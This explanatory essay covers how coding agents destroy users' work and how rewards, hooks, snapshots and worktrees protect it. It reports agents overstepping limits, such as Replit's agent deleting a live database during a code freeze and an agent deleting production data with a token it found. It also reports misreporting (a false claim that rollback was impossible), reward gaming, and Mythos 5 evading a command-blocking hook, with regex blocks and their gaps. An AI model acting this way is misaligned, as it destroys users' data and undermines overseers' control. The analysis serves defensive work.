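### Finding a lost commit is easier than putting it back

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained small Qwen3 models on recorded terminal sessions. They taught the models to predict the terminal's output as well as the agent's commands, which are the usual training target, and then continued with reinforcement learning. One of their test tasks was `fix-git`, from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a user has changed a personal website, switched to `master`, and can no longer find the changes. The agent has to find and merge them.

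Agents trained with every method found the lost commit with `git reflog` within a few turns, but getting it onto `master` was much harder. After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way failed all 16 attempts, while the one that had also learned to predict output succeeded at least once. In one successful attempt, a `git cherry-pick` left the session stuck in a pager, the program that shows long output one screen at a time. Git refused another cherry-pick because it would have overwritten local changes, and a patch didn't apply. The agent eventually put the content back by hand and committed it.

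Another attempt that passed the automatic check used `git reset --hard` and may have removed the newest commit from `master`. In the published transcript, the lost commit branches off one commit before the tip of `master`, so resetting `master` directly to the lost commit would remove that tip. The paper doesn't include the commit the agent reset to.

### Why passing the tests teaches so little about saving

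Most public training for coding agents relies on similar checks. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, two public collections of training tasks, score an attempt by running the project's tests on the final code. Developers often use such collections to gather successful sessions for a model to imitate. A model trained this way also learns whatever git habits the recorded agent had.

Reinforcement learning gives no direct reason to commit either. Zhang and colleagues use a common method called GRPO, which runs a group of rollouts on the same task (16 in their case) and compares their rewards. Each rollout gets an advantage:

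```
advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation
```

A positive advantage makes a rollout's steps more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Suppose 8 of the 16 rollouts pass and get a reward of 1, and the other 8 get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every passing rollout has an advantage of +1, whether or not the agent made commits. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if half the rollouts erased someone's work.

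A commit can therefore affect the reward only by changing the agent's chance of passing. It slightly lowers that chance when the agent is short of time or steps, and raises the chance when the agent later needs the saved version and knows to go back to it.

### What an earlier version is worth

*Coherence Collapse* allows a rough estimate of how often that happens. Seven models, including GPT-5 and several from the Qwen3 family, each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, for a total of 3,500 attempts. In 914 failed attempts, the agent edited the right functions but got the code wrong. The researchers measured how much each agent's earlier edits overlapped with the reference fix, and classed 97 of the 914 as nearly correct fixes that a later edit had spoiled. Those 97 include the five validated rescues mentioned earlier and 25 near matches.

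Even if a commit had rescued all 30, the success rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. The 5 validated rescues would have raised it by about 0.14 points. In reinforcement learning, an improvement that small would be hard to distinguish from everything else that makes a rollout pass or fail. Committing may help more on longer tasks, but in this study the share of failures with a spoiled fix was about the same in short and long attempts.

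The median gap between the nearly correct edit and the one that spoiled it was six steps. A single commit at the start wouldn't have contained the fix, so the agent would have needed to save as it went. The paper suggests running tests after each edit and freezing a version that passes, and estimates that a simple implementation could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs. This method would also use the tests that decide whether the task counts as solved, which SWE-bench normally hides from the agent. In practice, an agent would have to use the project's existing tests or write its own.

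A more common failure in the study, accounting for 266 of the 914, was thrashing, where the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits survived. In one case, GPT-5 was fixing how Django, a web framework, reads two-digit years. Two of its edits failed because they targeted text that its earlier edits had already changed. It then stopped editing that file and changed an unrelated one. Going back to a clean copy might have helped, but nobody tested this.

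Saving can also save time. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, define the advantage of a checkpoint at a state *s* as:

```
advantage(s) = J(s, skip) − J(s, checkpoint)
```

J is the expected time spent creating the checkpoint and recovering from a later failure. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-5.4 work on 12 tasks in Codex, simulated a failure, and made the agent recover once with the checkpoint and once without it. They ran 53 of these pairs.

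The first checkpoint saved 100.0 seconds per task after subtracting the 4.41 seconds it took to create. A second checkpoint one step later saved −1.1 seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second checkpoint preserved 41.8 seconds of work, but an agent that loses work solves the problem again instead of replaying its earlier steps, and this can take less time than it did before.

These figures assume that a failure happens. On average, the first checkpoint takes about 4 seconds and avoids a loss of about 104, so it saves time overall if the chance of a failure is above roughly 4%. The tasks were short, with three or four steps and about three-quarters of the work in the first. Later checkpoints should save more time on a job with several long steps.

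Akewar and Ranjan also compared the agent's ratings of each step's importance with the measured value of the checkpoints. For first checkpoints, the correlation was −0.58. Ten tasks are too few to be confident, but this is reason to doubt that agents can already identify when saving is worthwhile.

In the experiment, a commit made before the agent's first edit has no value, because the original workspace could always be restored. Yet this is the commit that matters most to a user. In the billing example, it would have protected the morning's work.

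Branches may also help an agent find better solutions. Some long-running agents work in a loop on one branch, committing each improvement and reverting each failure, so they tend to refine their first promising idea and drop the alternatives. Virk and colleagues' system keeps each alternative on its own branch. In a case study on speeding up a language model's output, it reached 4.58 times the speed of a plain baseline after about 11 hours, while a single-branch loop reached 1.80 times after about 12. Their agents also had fresh conversations and a coordinator, so we can't attribute the difference to branches alone.

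### Earlier attempts to reward reversibility

If the final tests don't reward saving work, a developer could reward it directly. Researchers worked on similar ideas years before coding agents existed, mostly for simulated robots and simple games.

In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues proposed *Leave No Trace*, in which an agent learns one policy for attempting a task and another for returning to its starting state. Before each action, the return policy's value function estimates how well the agent could get back afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent stops and returns to the start. A coding agent can already restore committed files with `git reset --hard`, so it doesn't need to learn how to return, only to check that it has a commit to return to.

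Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalises an agent for closing off options. It compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

```
penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(current, x))
```

R(a, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state *a* to state *x*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. If R were simply 1 for reachable states and 0 for unreachable ones, the penalty would be the share of states that the agent can't reach now but would still be able to reach if it had done nothing.

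This formula would miss most losses if applied literally to files. An agent can type any text, so every version of `invoice.py` remains reachable in principle, including the one it has just erased. But the user no longer knows what to type to recreate that version. A useful measure for coding agents would have to count only the versions someone could restore without already knowing their contents.

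Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Turner and colleagues in 2019, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed learning reversibility from experience by training a classifier to tell which of two observations came first. An order that is easy to predict suggests a change that is hard to undo. This might not work well with git, because a history normally gets longer with every commit, so the classifier could learn to treat the commits themselves as irreversible.

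More recent work on language-model agents often uses reversibility to control actions at run time. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites reset policies and relative reachability as precedents for a shared way of declaring which tool calls an agent can undo. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls from 0 to 1 and rejects those that score too low. A call can score highly if another tool reverses it, scores less if a tool can only partly make up for it, and gets 0 if it has an external side effect. Developers could turn such a score into a training reward, but *POLAR* doesn't use it that way.

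*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action exactly undoes it, and treats the degree of reversibility as a property of the task that is known before the agent starts. This doesn't fit Git well, because an agent can't undo the loss of uncommitted edits after `git reset --hard`, but can recover them if it committed them first. A reward for coding agents would therefore have to depend on what the agent has committed as well as which command it runs.

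### A toy reward

The following reward is an illustration, not something a developer is known to use. Before each risky command, such as a hard reset or `git clean`, the grader copies the files. Afterwards, it counts the lines that have disappeared from the disk and that no commit, stash or snapshot contains. The reward is:

```
reward = 1 if the final tests pass, otherwise 0
         − 0.002 × (total unrecoverable lines)
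```

Suppose the user of the billing program has changed 40 lines in `invoice.py` without committing them and has a new, untracked 60-line file, `tax.py`. The agent's first attempt at refactoring adds 120 lines and fails. In both rollouts below, its second attempt passes the tests.

| Step | Rollout without saving | Unrecoverable lines | Rollout with saving | Unrecoverable lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
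| 1 | Refactors and fails | | Commits everything, refactors and fails | |
| 2 | `git reset --hard` | 160 | Commits the failed edits, then resets to the saved commit | 0 |
| 3 | `git clean -fd` | 60 | Has nothing to clean | 0 |
| 4 | Refactors again and passes | | Refactors again and passes | |
| Reward | 1 − 0.44 = **0.56** | 220 | 1 − 0 = **1.00** | 0 |

A reward based only on the tests would give both rollouts a score of 1. With the toy reward, GRPO would favour the one that saved its work. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a small penalty can have a large effect when every rollout in the group passes the tests.

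The reward depends on which losses count. Of the 220 lines, 120 are the agent's own failed edits, which perhaps nobody wants. If the grader ignores them, the careless rollout scores 0.80. But then the agent has no reason to save its own good intermediate versions, as the runs in *Coherence Collapse* needed to do. A developer could compromise by giving the agent's lines a tenth of the weight of other lines.

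The grader also needs a way to identify risky commands. A fixed list would miss the Python script that emptied dozens of source files. Checking every change to the disk would penalise ordinary editing, because agents constantly replace lines they have just written. In training with a simulated user, the grader has a record of which lines the user wrote and could check those after every step.

Counting lines is a crude way to set the penalty. A corrected tax rate is one line and adds 0.002 to the penalty, while a build log of 10,000 lines adds 20, far more than the reward for finishing the task. The grader would need to cap the penalty and exempt a list of files that anyone can rebuild.

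### How an agent could game the reward, or do harm

The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to commit after every step, which wastes time and fills the history with meaningless commits. A bonus for each commit would be worse, because the agent could earn it with those same meaningless commits. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives a similar bonus of 0.1 per tool call and limits the total to 1, to stop the model from repeating meaningless calls for the reward. Since a success is worth 1 and a failure −1, the limit keeps a failed rollout from scoring above a successful one, but a successful rollout could still earn the full bonus with ten pointless calls.

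*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) addresses the same problem with a budget. Its penalty, adapted here to commits, is −α × max(0, n − B)/B, where n is the number of commits and B is the budget. With a budget of three commits and α set to 0.1, an agent that makes twelve loses 0.30. Each commit over the budget lowers the reward by about 0.033, as much as losing 17 lines in the toy reward. An agent that has used up its budget would therefore get a higher reward by losing 16 lines than by committing them. Any such limit trades some of the user's work for fewer commits, and a developer would have to set it deliberately.

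The reward also encourages an agent to commit things that don't belong in a repository. Suppose the billing project contains a file with a payment password that nobody has told git to ignore. `git add -A` puts it in the commit, and the grader counts it as another saved file. If the grader counts ignored files too, the agent has a reason to force-add the customer database. Such a commit does little harm while it stays on the user's machine, but pushing it could expose the contents. Developers could plant fake passwords in training repositories and fail any rollout that puts one in a commit on a shared branch.

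Committing the user's unfinished work can cause trouble even when no line is lost. If the user pushes the branch before the agent removes its saving commit, colleagues receive the half-written tax code. The user may also have staged some edits for the next commit and deliberately left others out. `git add -A` stages everything, and the later `git reset HEAD~1` unstages everything, so the user has to choose again which edits to stage. The toy reward doesn't penalize this, because all the lines are still on disk.

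The agent could avoid this by saving outside the user's branch. `git stash create` records the staged and unstaged changes to tracked files as a commit, without changing the branch, the staging area or the files. The agent would have to copy untracked files separately, give the commit a name so that git keeps it, and tell the user where it is. The toy reward doesn't check whether the agent tells the user, so an agent could earn the full reward without doing so.

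A cluttered history also makes later work harder for the reviewers and other agents who have to read it. In one repair attempt that Jiang and colleagues examined, an agent repeatedly reconsidered a correct fix because it conflicted with a misleading commit message. An agent could keep its frequent saves on a private branch and split the finished change into a few clean commits for everyone else. Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that the stronger models could already split changes reasonably well.

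Finally, the reward might teach nothing if the training harness copies all the files before every command. Every lost line would then be in a snapshot, so the penalty would always be zero and an agent that never saves would score as well as one that does. That agent could later erase a user's work in a harness that takes no snapshots. To train the habit, developers would have to turn the snapshots off or ignore them when calculating the penalty.

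## Can rules, command blocks and automatic snapshots replace the trained habit?

Automatic snapshots come closest to replacing the trained habit. If the harness copies the user's files before anything risky happens, training the agent to save them might be unnecessary. Several coding tools now take snapshots, but most current products take them too rarely, or of too few files, to replace the habit completely. Most of these tools also rely on written instructions and on blocks against particular commands.

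### Written rules

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) includes the full prompt of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The prompt lets the model "freely take local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests" but requires it to ask before a forced push, a hard reset, deleting a branch or overwriting uncommitted changes. It also limits a user's approval to what the user actually approved. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its user's approval when it targeted three virtual machines the user hadn't named.

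An agent that obeyed this prompt could still lose work. The prompt treats editing as reversible, but git can't restore a file's uncommitted changes once an edit overwrites them. The prompt also includes the rule "NEVER commit changes unless the user explicitly asks", so an agent following it couldn't make the commit that would protect the work in the billing example without being asked. That rule suits users who want control of their own history, and OpenDev compensates by taking snapshots outside the user's repository. In a harness without snapshots, the rule would keep the agent from committing on its own, which is the easiest precaution.

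Agents also follow rules less well as a session goes on. Bui writes that models follow instructions reliably at the start but routinely break them after 30 or more tool calls, a figure that comes from experience building OpenDev rather than from measurement. An agent may well be past that point when its refactoring fails and it considers resetting everything. To counter this decline, OpenDev inserts short reminders just before a decision, and limits their number because models learn to ignore a reminder that appears every turn. However, none of the reminder categories Bui lists concerns git.

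*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites ContextCov, a system that turns written instructions into checks that a program can run. Compliance rose from 67.0% to 88.3%. The paper also cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions, in which the length and order of the instruction file had no significant effect on how well agents obeyed it. This is consistent with Bui's complaint, which is about long conversations rather than long instruction files.

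### Six weeks of failures in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study follows one repository from 4 September to 15 October 2026. The repository holds his notes and small scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork, and three agent tools edited it daily under shared rules. He searched the git log, change logs and his diary for agent failures, and recorded each failure, its fix and whether it came back. Language models did the first two rounds of classification, and he decided the cases where their labels differed.

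He found 118 failures. The largest group was 48 cases of outdated documentation, and only 6 failures were destructive or risky actions. One of those 6 recurred after a fix and one did not. The records for the other four were too short or too sparse to tell.

He then replayed five past failures, each in two throwaway clones. One clone held the repository as it was just before the fix, and the other added only the fix. In one of the original incidents, an agent had found a half-finished rebase and run `git reset --hard`, which wiped uncommitted notes. The fix was a script that blocks the command. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given the same situation three times in each clone and never tried the reset. In all six runs, it checked `git status` and `git diff` and saved the uncommitted changes to a patch file before sorting out the repository.

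This comes close to the missing test of whether agents save work unasked, and the result is encouraging. But the runs took place inside the repository's harness, with its other rules, and a half-finished rebase draws more attention to git than an ordinary refactoring does. Six clean runs are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 39%. We can't attribute the improvement to the newer model, because the original incidents involved Claude Opus models and Antigravity, not an older Sonnet.

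The replays provide only a little evidence on whether written rules or automatic checks work better. Sonnet 4.5 badly overestimated how long work would take in two of three runs, both with and without a written rule about time estimates. An automatic check for out-of-date counts worked better. Sonnet 5.5 left wrong counts in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. Neither failure involved losing files, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi calls the results exploratory. He designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay, so the study is more useful for its account of how particular safeguards failed than for its percentages.

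### Blocking commands before they run

A harness can run a hook script before each shell command. In Claude Code, the hook receives the proposed command and can deny it. If it does, Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason, according to Anthropic's hooks documentation. If the hook returns nothing, the command still has to pass the usual permission checks.

The typical hook looks for forbidden text. yurukusa, in *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters*, publishes one with these two patterns:

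```
git\s+reset\s+--hard
git\s+clean\s+-[a-zA-Z]*f
```

The patterns catch the usual forms, but the first misses `git reset HEAD~1 --hard` because the commit's name comes before the option. The second misses both `git clean -d -f` and `git clean --force`. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's script similarly missed `git -C <path> reset --hard`, where the directory comes first. It also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and did so again weeks later.

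yurukusa writes that the model can't bypass a hook. It can't stop the hook from running, but it can phrase the command differently, as Mythos 5 did when it put the word "git" in a variable to get past a block. A model that has no wish to evade anything might also use another spelling by chance.

A hook that only matches the command's text would block safe resets along with harmful ones. In the billing example, it would stop both the careful agent and the careless one, because both run `git reset --hard`. A better hook would check for uncommitted changes in the working tree and, if it found any, either block the command or save them first. That hook is harder to write, and even the simple kind is easy to get wrong. In *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, Crosley warns that a hook must exit with code 2 to block a command, and that code 1, the usual Unix exit code for failure, doesn't block it.

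Simple hooks still stop a lot of commands. In 74 of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's sessions, his script blocked all four attempted forced pushes and 13 of 19 recursive deletions. The counts don't show how many of the blocked commands would have destroyed anything he wanted to keep.

The more basic limit is that commands can cause harm together even when each is harmless on its own. Suppose an agent moves `tax.py` into a temporary folder to see whether the old tests pass, and an hour later empties the folder. Both steps are ordinary, but together they delete the user's work. The agent that copied an outdated public version over months of local changes didn't need a forbidden command either. A hook that checks one command at a time has no record of what the earlier ones did.

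OpenDev has a block that avoids much of this by checking the file instead of the command. It records when the agent last read each file. If the file has changed since then, the editing tool rejects the edit with a message to read the file again. This would stop an agent from overwriting a tax rate that the user had corrected in the meantime. Another OpenDev tool creates files but cannot replace existing ones. Neither check applies if the agent writes to the file through a shell command.

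Branch protection runs on the server, so an agent can't get around it by rewording a command, but it protects only work that has been pushed. A hosting service such as GitHub can reject forced pushes to chosen branches, prevent those branches from being deleted, and accept changes only through a reviewed pull request. Rejecting forced pushes isn't enough by itself, because an agent can still use an ordinary push to send a commit that deletes every file. Requiring review covers that case, as long as the reviewer notices the deletion and the agent doesn't have credentials that can turn the protection off.

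### Prompts that users stop reading

Asking the user to approve each command should catch cases that no pattern anticipates, but people get tired of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and how some turn off all the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites the post's figure that users approve 93% of prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but users who click "approve" without reading will usually be right and get into the habit.

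Dismissing a warning once can have effects much later. In the unexplained Cursor incident, where something stashed the changes to 45 files, staff asked whether the user had ever dismissed a dialog headed "Overwrite uncommitted changes?". The dialog has an option not to show it again for that agent, and *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* quotes the staff's suggestion that choosing this option could have allowed later operations to run silently.

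Anthropic has since replaced most of the prompts with a classifier, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It checks each tool call and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. A classifier can assess unfamiliar commands, which a text pattern can't, and it avoids the fatigue of a person approving prompts. But it can be wrong, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi notes that such classifiers still miss some edits that go beyond the user's request.

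### Automatic snapshots

A snapshot can restore work even if nobody recognised the danger, provided the harness took it in time and it includes the right files. Products differ a great deal in when they take snapshots and which files they include.

| Tool | When it saves | On by default | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Yes | Shell commands, most subagent edits, linked files |
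| Cursor | On each prompt where the agent changes code | Yes | The user's own edits, some subagent edits |
| Gemini CLI | When the user approves a file-changing tool | No | No documented trigger for shell commands |
| Cline | After every tool use, including commands | Yes | Edits the user makes just before a command |
| Aider | After each of its edits, and before editing a file with unsaved changes | Yes | Files that git ignores |
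| Hermes Agent | Before file edits and certain shell commands, once per turn | No | Unlisted commands, files over 10 MB |

Claude Code keeps copies of the files that its editing tools change. According to Anthropic's checkpoint documentation, it keeps copies for the 100 most recent prompts in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a copy. It doesn't track changes made by shell commands. In the billing example, Claude Code should be able to restore `invoice.py` as it was before the request, because the agent changed that file with an editing tool before resetting it. If the agent then ran `git clean` and deleted a `tax.py` it had never edited, there would be no copy to restore.

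Staff confirm in *Cursor 3* that the current version of Cursor still makes a checkpoint on every prompt where the agent changes code. A copy of Cursor's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026) advises using checkpoints only to undo the agent's changes, and an older page from Cursor explains that they don't track manual edits. They also don't fully cover changes made by subagents. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a staff member recommends using `git reset` to undo the rest. Only a hard reset would restore the files, and it would also discard the user's uncommitted edits. One user complains in *First class support for temporary changes* that restoring is unreliable when both the user and the agent have edited a file. The user prefers git but adds that "you have to remember to do it", which is the problem a trained habit would solve.

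Gemini CLI, Cline, Hermes Agent and OpenDev use a shadow repository, a second git repository that records the same project files but keeps its history elsewhere, so the user's branches and staging area stay untouched. The shadow repository can save the whole project, including new files the user has never added to git, so it can protect work that the agent didn't know it was about to change.

Cline saves most often. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, it commits to the shadow repository after every edit or command, which also preserves the agent's good intermediate versions. Saving only afterward leaves a small gap. If the user changes `invoice.py` by hand after the latest snapshot and the agent then runs `git restore invoice.py`, the change is lost before Cline takes its next snapshot. Saving before each command as well would close the gap but add storage and delay, which Cline already warns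 about for large repositories.

Gemini CLI saves the project's files before a change, but only if the user has turned the feature on. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that the restore command returns all files in the project to their saved state, so it removes from the disk any work the user has done since then, along with the agent's.

Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, handles this better. It records a hash of each file it writes. If a file no longer matches its hash when the user rolls back, someone else must have edited it, so Hermes leaves it alone. Hermes checks only whole files, so if the user and the agent both changed `invoice.py`, the agent's changes stay in too. Hermes also takes a snapshot before listed shell commands such as `rm` and `git reset`. The list in Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* doesn't include `git restore` or an ordinary Python script, so matching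 command names is a weakness here too. Hermes takes at most one snapshot per directory in each turn, so if one message starts a four-hour job, Hermes saves only the starting point.

Nous Research turned automatic snapshots off by default because most users never roll back and the storage adds up. That is reasonable for most sessions, but a user who has not turned them on will have nothing to roll back to the first time they need it.

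Aider is different because it commits to the user's real repository. Aider's *Git integration* describes how it commits each of its own edits and, before editing a file with uncommitted changes, commits those changes separately. It also labels its own commits, so the agent doesn't have to work out who changed what, which GPT-5.5 often failed to do. This builds something very close to the saving habit into the harness, but users get commits they didn't ask for. By default, Aider also skips the project's pre-commit hooks, so a hook that looks for passwords wouldn't run.

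OpenDev's snapshots cover only the project's directory and leave out files on the project's ignore list, so they could not restore an ignored file such as `customers.db` after it was deleted. Bui's claim that they make all changes to the file system reversible is therefore too strong. A few products cover more. Replit, for example, can restore the app's database along with its code.

Automatic saving can also cause accidents. To stop agents from working on outdated copies, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a timer that regularly pulled new commits, stashing local changes first and reapplying them afterwards. It did this 197 times, and some of the stashes caused conflicts while an agent was working. He later made the timer wait until no agent was active.

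### Separate worktrees and automatic recording

Giving each agent its own worktree prevents many of these collisions. An agent that resets or cleans its own directory doesn't touch the user's files. Cursor 3, released in April 2026, lets users manage agents in separate worktrees from its main agent window. A blog post by baeseokjae credits this with "zero risk" of agents overwriting one another's work, which is true only of ordinary edits inside each directory. The worktrees share branches and a single list of stashes, so one agent can drop another's stash, and `git filter-repo` can rewrite everybody's history. An agent can also leave its directory unless a sandbox confines it, and merging can still produce conflicts. Nous Research sensibly recommends using worktrees and snapshots together.

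Jujutsu, a newer version control program that can store its data in a git repository, removes much of the need to remember to save. Nearly every Jujutsu command starts by recording the current files in a commit, including new files that nobody has added. It also logs each operation, so a user can return the repository to an earlier state. In the billing example, a single `jj status` before the refactoring would have saved both `invoice.py` and `tax.py`.

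Jujutsu saves changes only when someone runs one of its commands, unless the user sets up a program to watch the files. If an agent edits a file five times and then runs Jujutsu, only the fifth version is saved. If the agent runs plain `git reset --hard` in a directory that both git and Jujutsu manage, any edits since the last Jujutsu command are lost. Jujutsu also leaves out ignored files and, by default, new files over 1 MiB. An agent trained on git would still need a habit of using Jujutsu consistently, though this habit is simpler.

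### Enforcement or training?

Crosley calls hooks the only layer that guarantees anything, because a rule or a habit leaves the decision to the model. Bui also wants enforcement outside the model, but doesn't think permission checks should be the main safeguard. Bui would rather leave dangerous tools out of the model's list, because a model that can see one may argue for an exception. This works well for an agent that only reads and plans, but most coding agents need a shell, where a single command can do nearly anything the missing tools could.

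Somebody has to think of each command block and snapshot in advance, whereas a trained model might recognise an unfamiliar danger. It can notice that `notes.md` looks like somebody's unfinished work, or ask why a machine's name isn't the one it expected. The model also keeps the habit in a harness that has no hooks. But the habit sometimes fails, and the user can't tell when.

The table shows roughly what each layer catches.

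| Failure | Written rule | Block | Snapshot | Separate worktree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reset over the user's uncommitted edits | Sometimes | If the pattern matches | If it includes those files | Yes |
| Script that empties source files | Sometimes | Rarely | If taken before the script ran | Protects the user's copy |
| Edit based on an outdated copy | Sometimes | With a freshness check | If taken after the user's edit | Until someone merges |
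| Forced push over a colleague's commit | Sometimes | Yes, on the server | No | No |
| Deletion of an ignored database | Sometimes | If the pattern matches | Rarely | Protects the user's copy |
| Loss of the agent's own good version | If it asks for regular commits | No | If taken at every step | No |

No single safeguard catches everything, so they protect more work when combined. In an invented example, agents reach 1,000 risky moments and take a destructive step in 25% of them, or 250 times. If the command-blocking hook misses a fifth of these steps, 50 get through, and if the snapshots lack the files in a tenth of those cases, users lose work 5 times. Training that cut the 25% to 5% would reduce the losses to 1.

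That calculation assumes the layers fail independently, and often they won't. If a hook and a snapshot trigger both rely on a list of command names, the unlisted Python script gets past both. An agent that responds to a block by trying another command also raises the hook's miss rate. Developers get more protection from combining layers that work differently, such as a server that checks branches, a snapshot taken regardless of the command, and a model that looks at `git status` before it starts.

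## How far does git's protection reach into databases, deployments and infrastructure?

Git can restore the text of committed files, but it can't reverse the effects of running the code in them. A script can empty a database, shut down a server or email a thousand customers without changing the repository. Most automatic snapshots that coding tools take have a similar limit because they copy only the project's directory.

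### A migration that drops a column

Suppose the billing program is now live and its database holds 5,000 customers. One column, `tax_id`, contains the tax number each customer typed in when signing up. The user asks an agent to simplify the invoices. The agent takes the tax number off them, and since no other code reads that column, it also writes a migration, a script that changes a database's structure:

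```
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN tax_id;
```

The agent commits the new code and the migration, then runs the migration on the live database. The next day an accountant points out that invoices need tax numbers, and the user asks the agent to undo the change.

| Step | Repository | Live database |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Old code, which reads `tax_id` | 5,000 tax numbers |
| Agent commits | New code and the migration | 5,000 tax numbers |
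| Agent runs the migration | No change | Column gone |
| Agent runs `git revert` | Old code again | Column still gone |

The revert works as designed but leaves the program in a worse state. The old code queries a column that doesn't exist, so it produces no invoices, whereas the new code produced them without tax numbers.

Developers often write a second script that reverses a migration. Here it would add back the `tax_id` column, which would stop the crashes but leave its 5,000 cells blank. Both scripts describe only the table's structure, so the tax ID numbers were never in git.

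A careful agent would leave the column in place, release the new invoices, and drop the column weeks later, after taking a backup. This takes almost no extra work, but the agent has to recognise that the one-line script that drops the column is more dangerous than the hundreds of lines of code around it.

Infrastructure code has the same limit. Terraform reads text files that describe servers and networks, then creates or destroys the real ones to match. If an agent deletes the lines describing a server and applies the change, Terraform destroys the server. Reverting the commit and applying again creates a new server of the same type, but its disk holds only what the code puts there.

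A push can also change a live system, because many teams have their hosting service deploy whatever arrives on the main branch. If an agent pushes a wrong tax rate, the site may start using it within minutes. Pushing a revert redeploys the old rate, but customers billed in the meantime still have incorrect invoices.

### Copies that the owners couldn't see

In three of the best-known incidents, the data came back from a copy that the owner couldn't see or had been told didn't exist.

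In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps, deleted a live database of Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a list by Adversa AI, which sells security for agents, reports the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

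The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later reported that it had worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually, presumably by starting the rollback himself. A git revert would have restored only code, but Replit's rollback also covers database changes, according to documentation quoted in The Stack. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones. That may protect users more than a better rollback would, because an agent working on a development copy can't easily reach the real records.

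PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem in the company's staging (test) environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the live database and its backups. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

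Crane published his account before Railway recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company restored the database from "disaster backups", which it stores offsite in case of hardware failure. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over an account, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating one made it easy to pick the broadest. Either way, a token that Crane had created to manage domain names could delete a database. Git played no part in the loss or the recovery.

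In the third case, text files did restore something. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes a course platform he managed with Terraform on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Terraform keeps a list of the real resources it manages in a state file. In February 2026, Grigorev had moved to a new computer without this file, so when he had Claude Code deploy another website, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and started creating duplicates.

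Grigorev stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also gave it an archive from the old computer that included the missing state file. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the current state file with the old one and ran `terraform destroy`. This destroyed the servers, the network and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but that is only part of the explanation, because the mistake just created duplicates. The agent put the real platform at risk when it swapped the state files, which Grigorev didn't notice.

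The automatic snapshots had disappeared with the database. AWS support found one that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in a single table. Meanwhile, he had fairly quickly rebuilt other parts of the infrastructure from the Terraform code, which could recreate the servers and network but none of those rows. Grigorev blames himself, and notes that Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate.

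### Disputed and partial accounts

The facts are less clear in the case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. GeekWire summarises a Financial Times report about a 13-hour outage of an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blames user error: a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. It also denies that a second event affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

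In its statement, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro deleted the environment, so both explanations could be right. The agent may have chosen to delete it, and the misconfigured role may have allowed the deletion. According to Adversa AI, engineers rebuilt the environment from backups and infrastructure templates. If so, git may well have helped, since teams usually keep such templates under version control.

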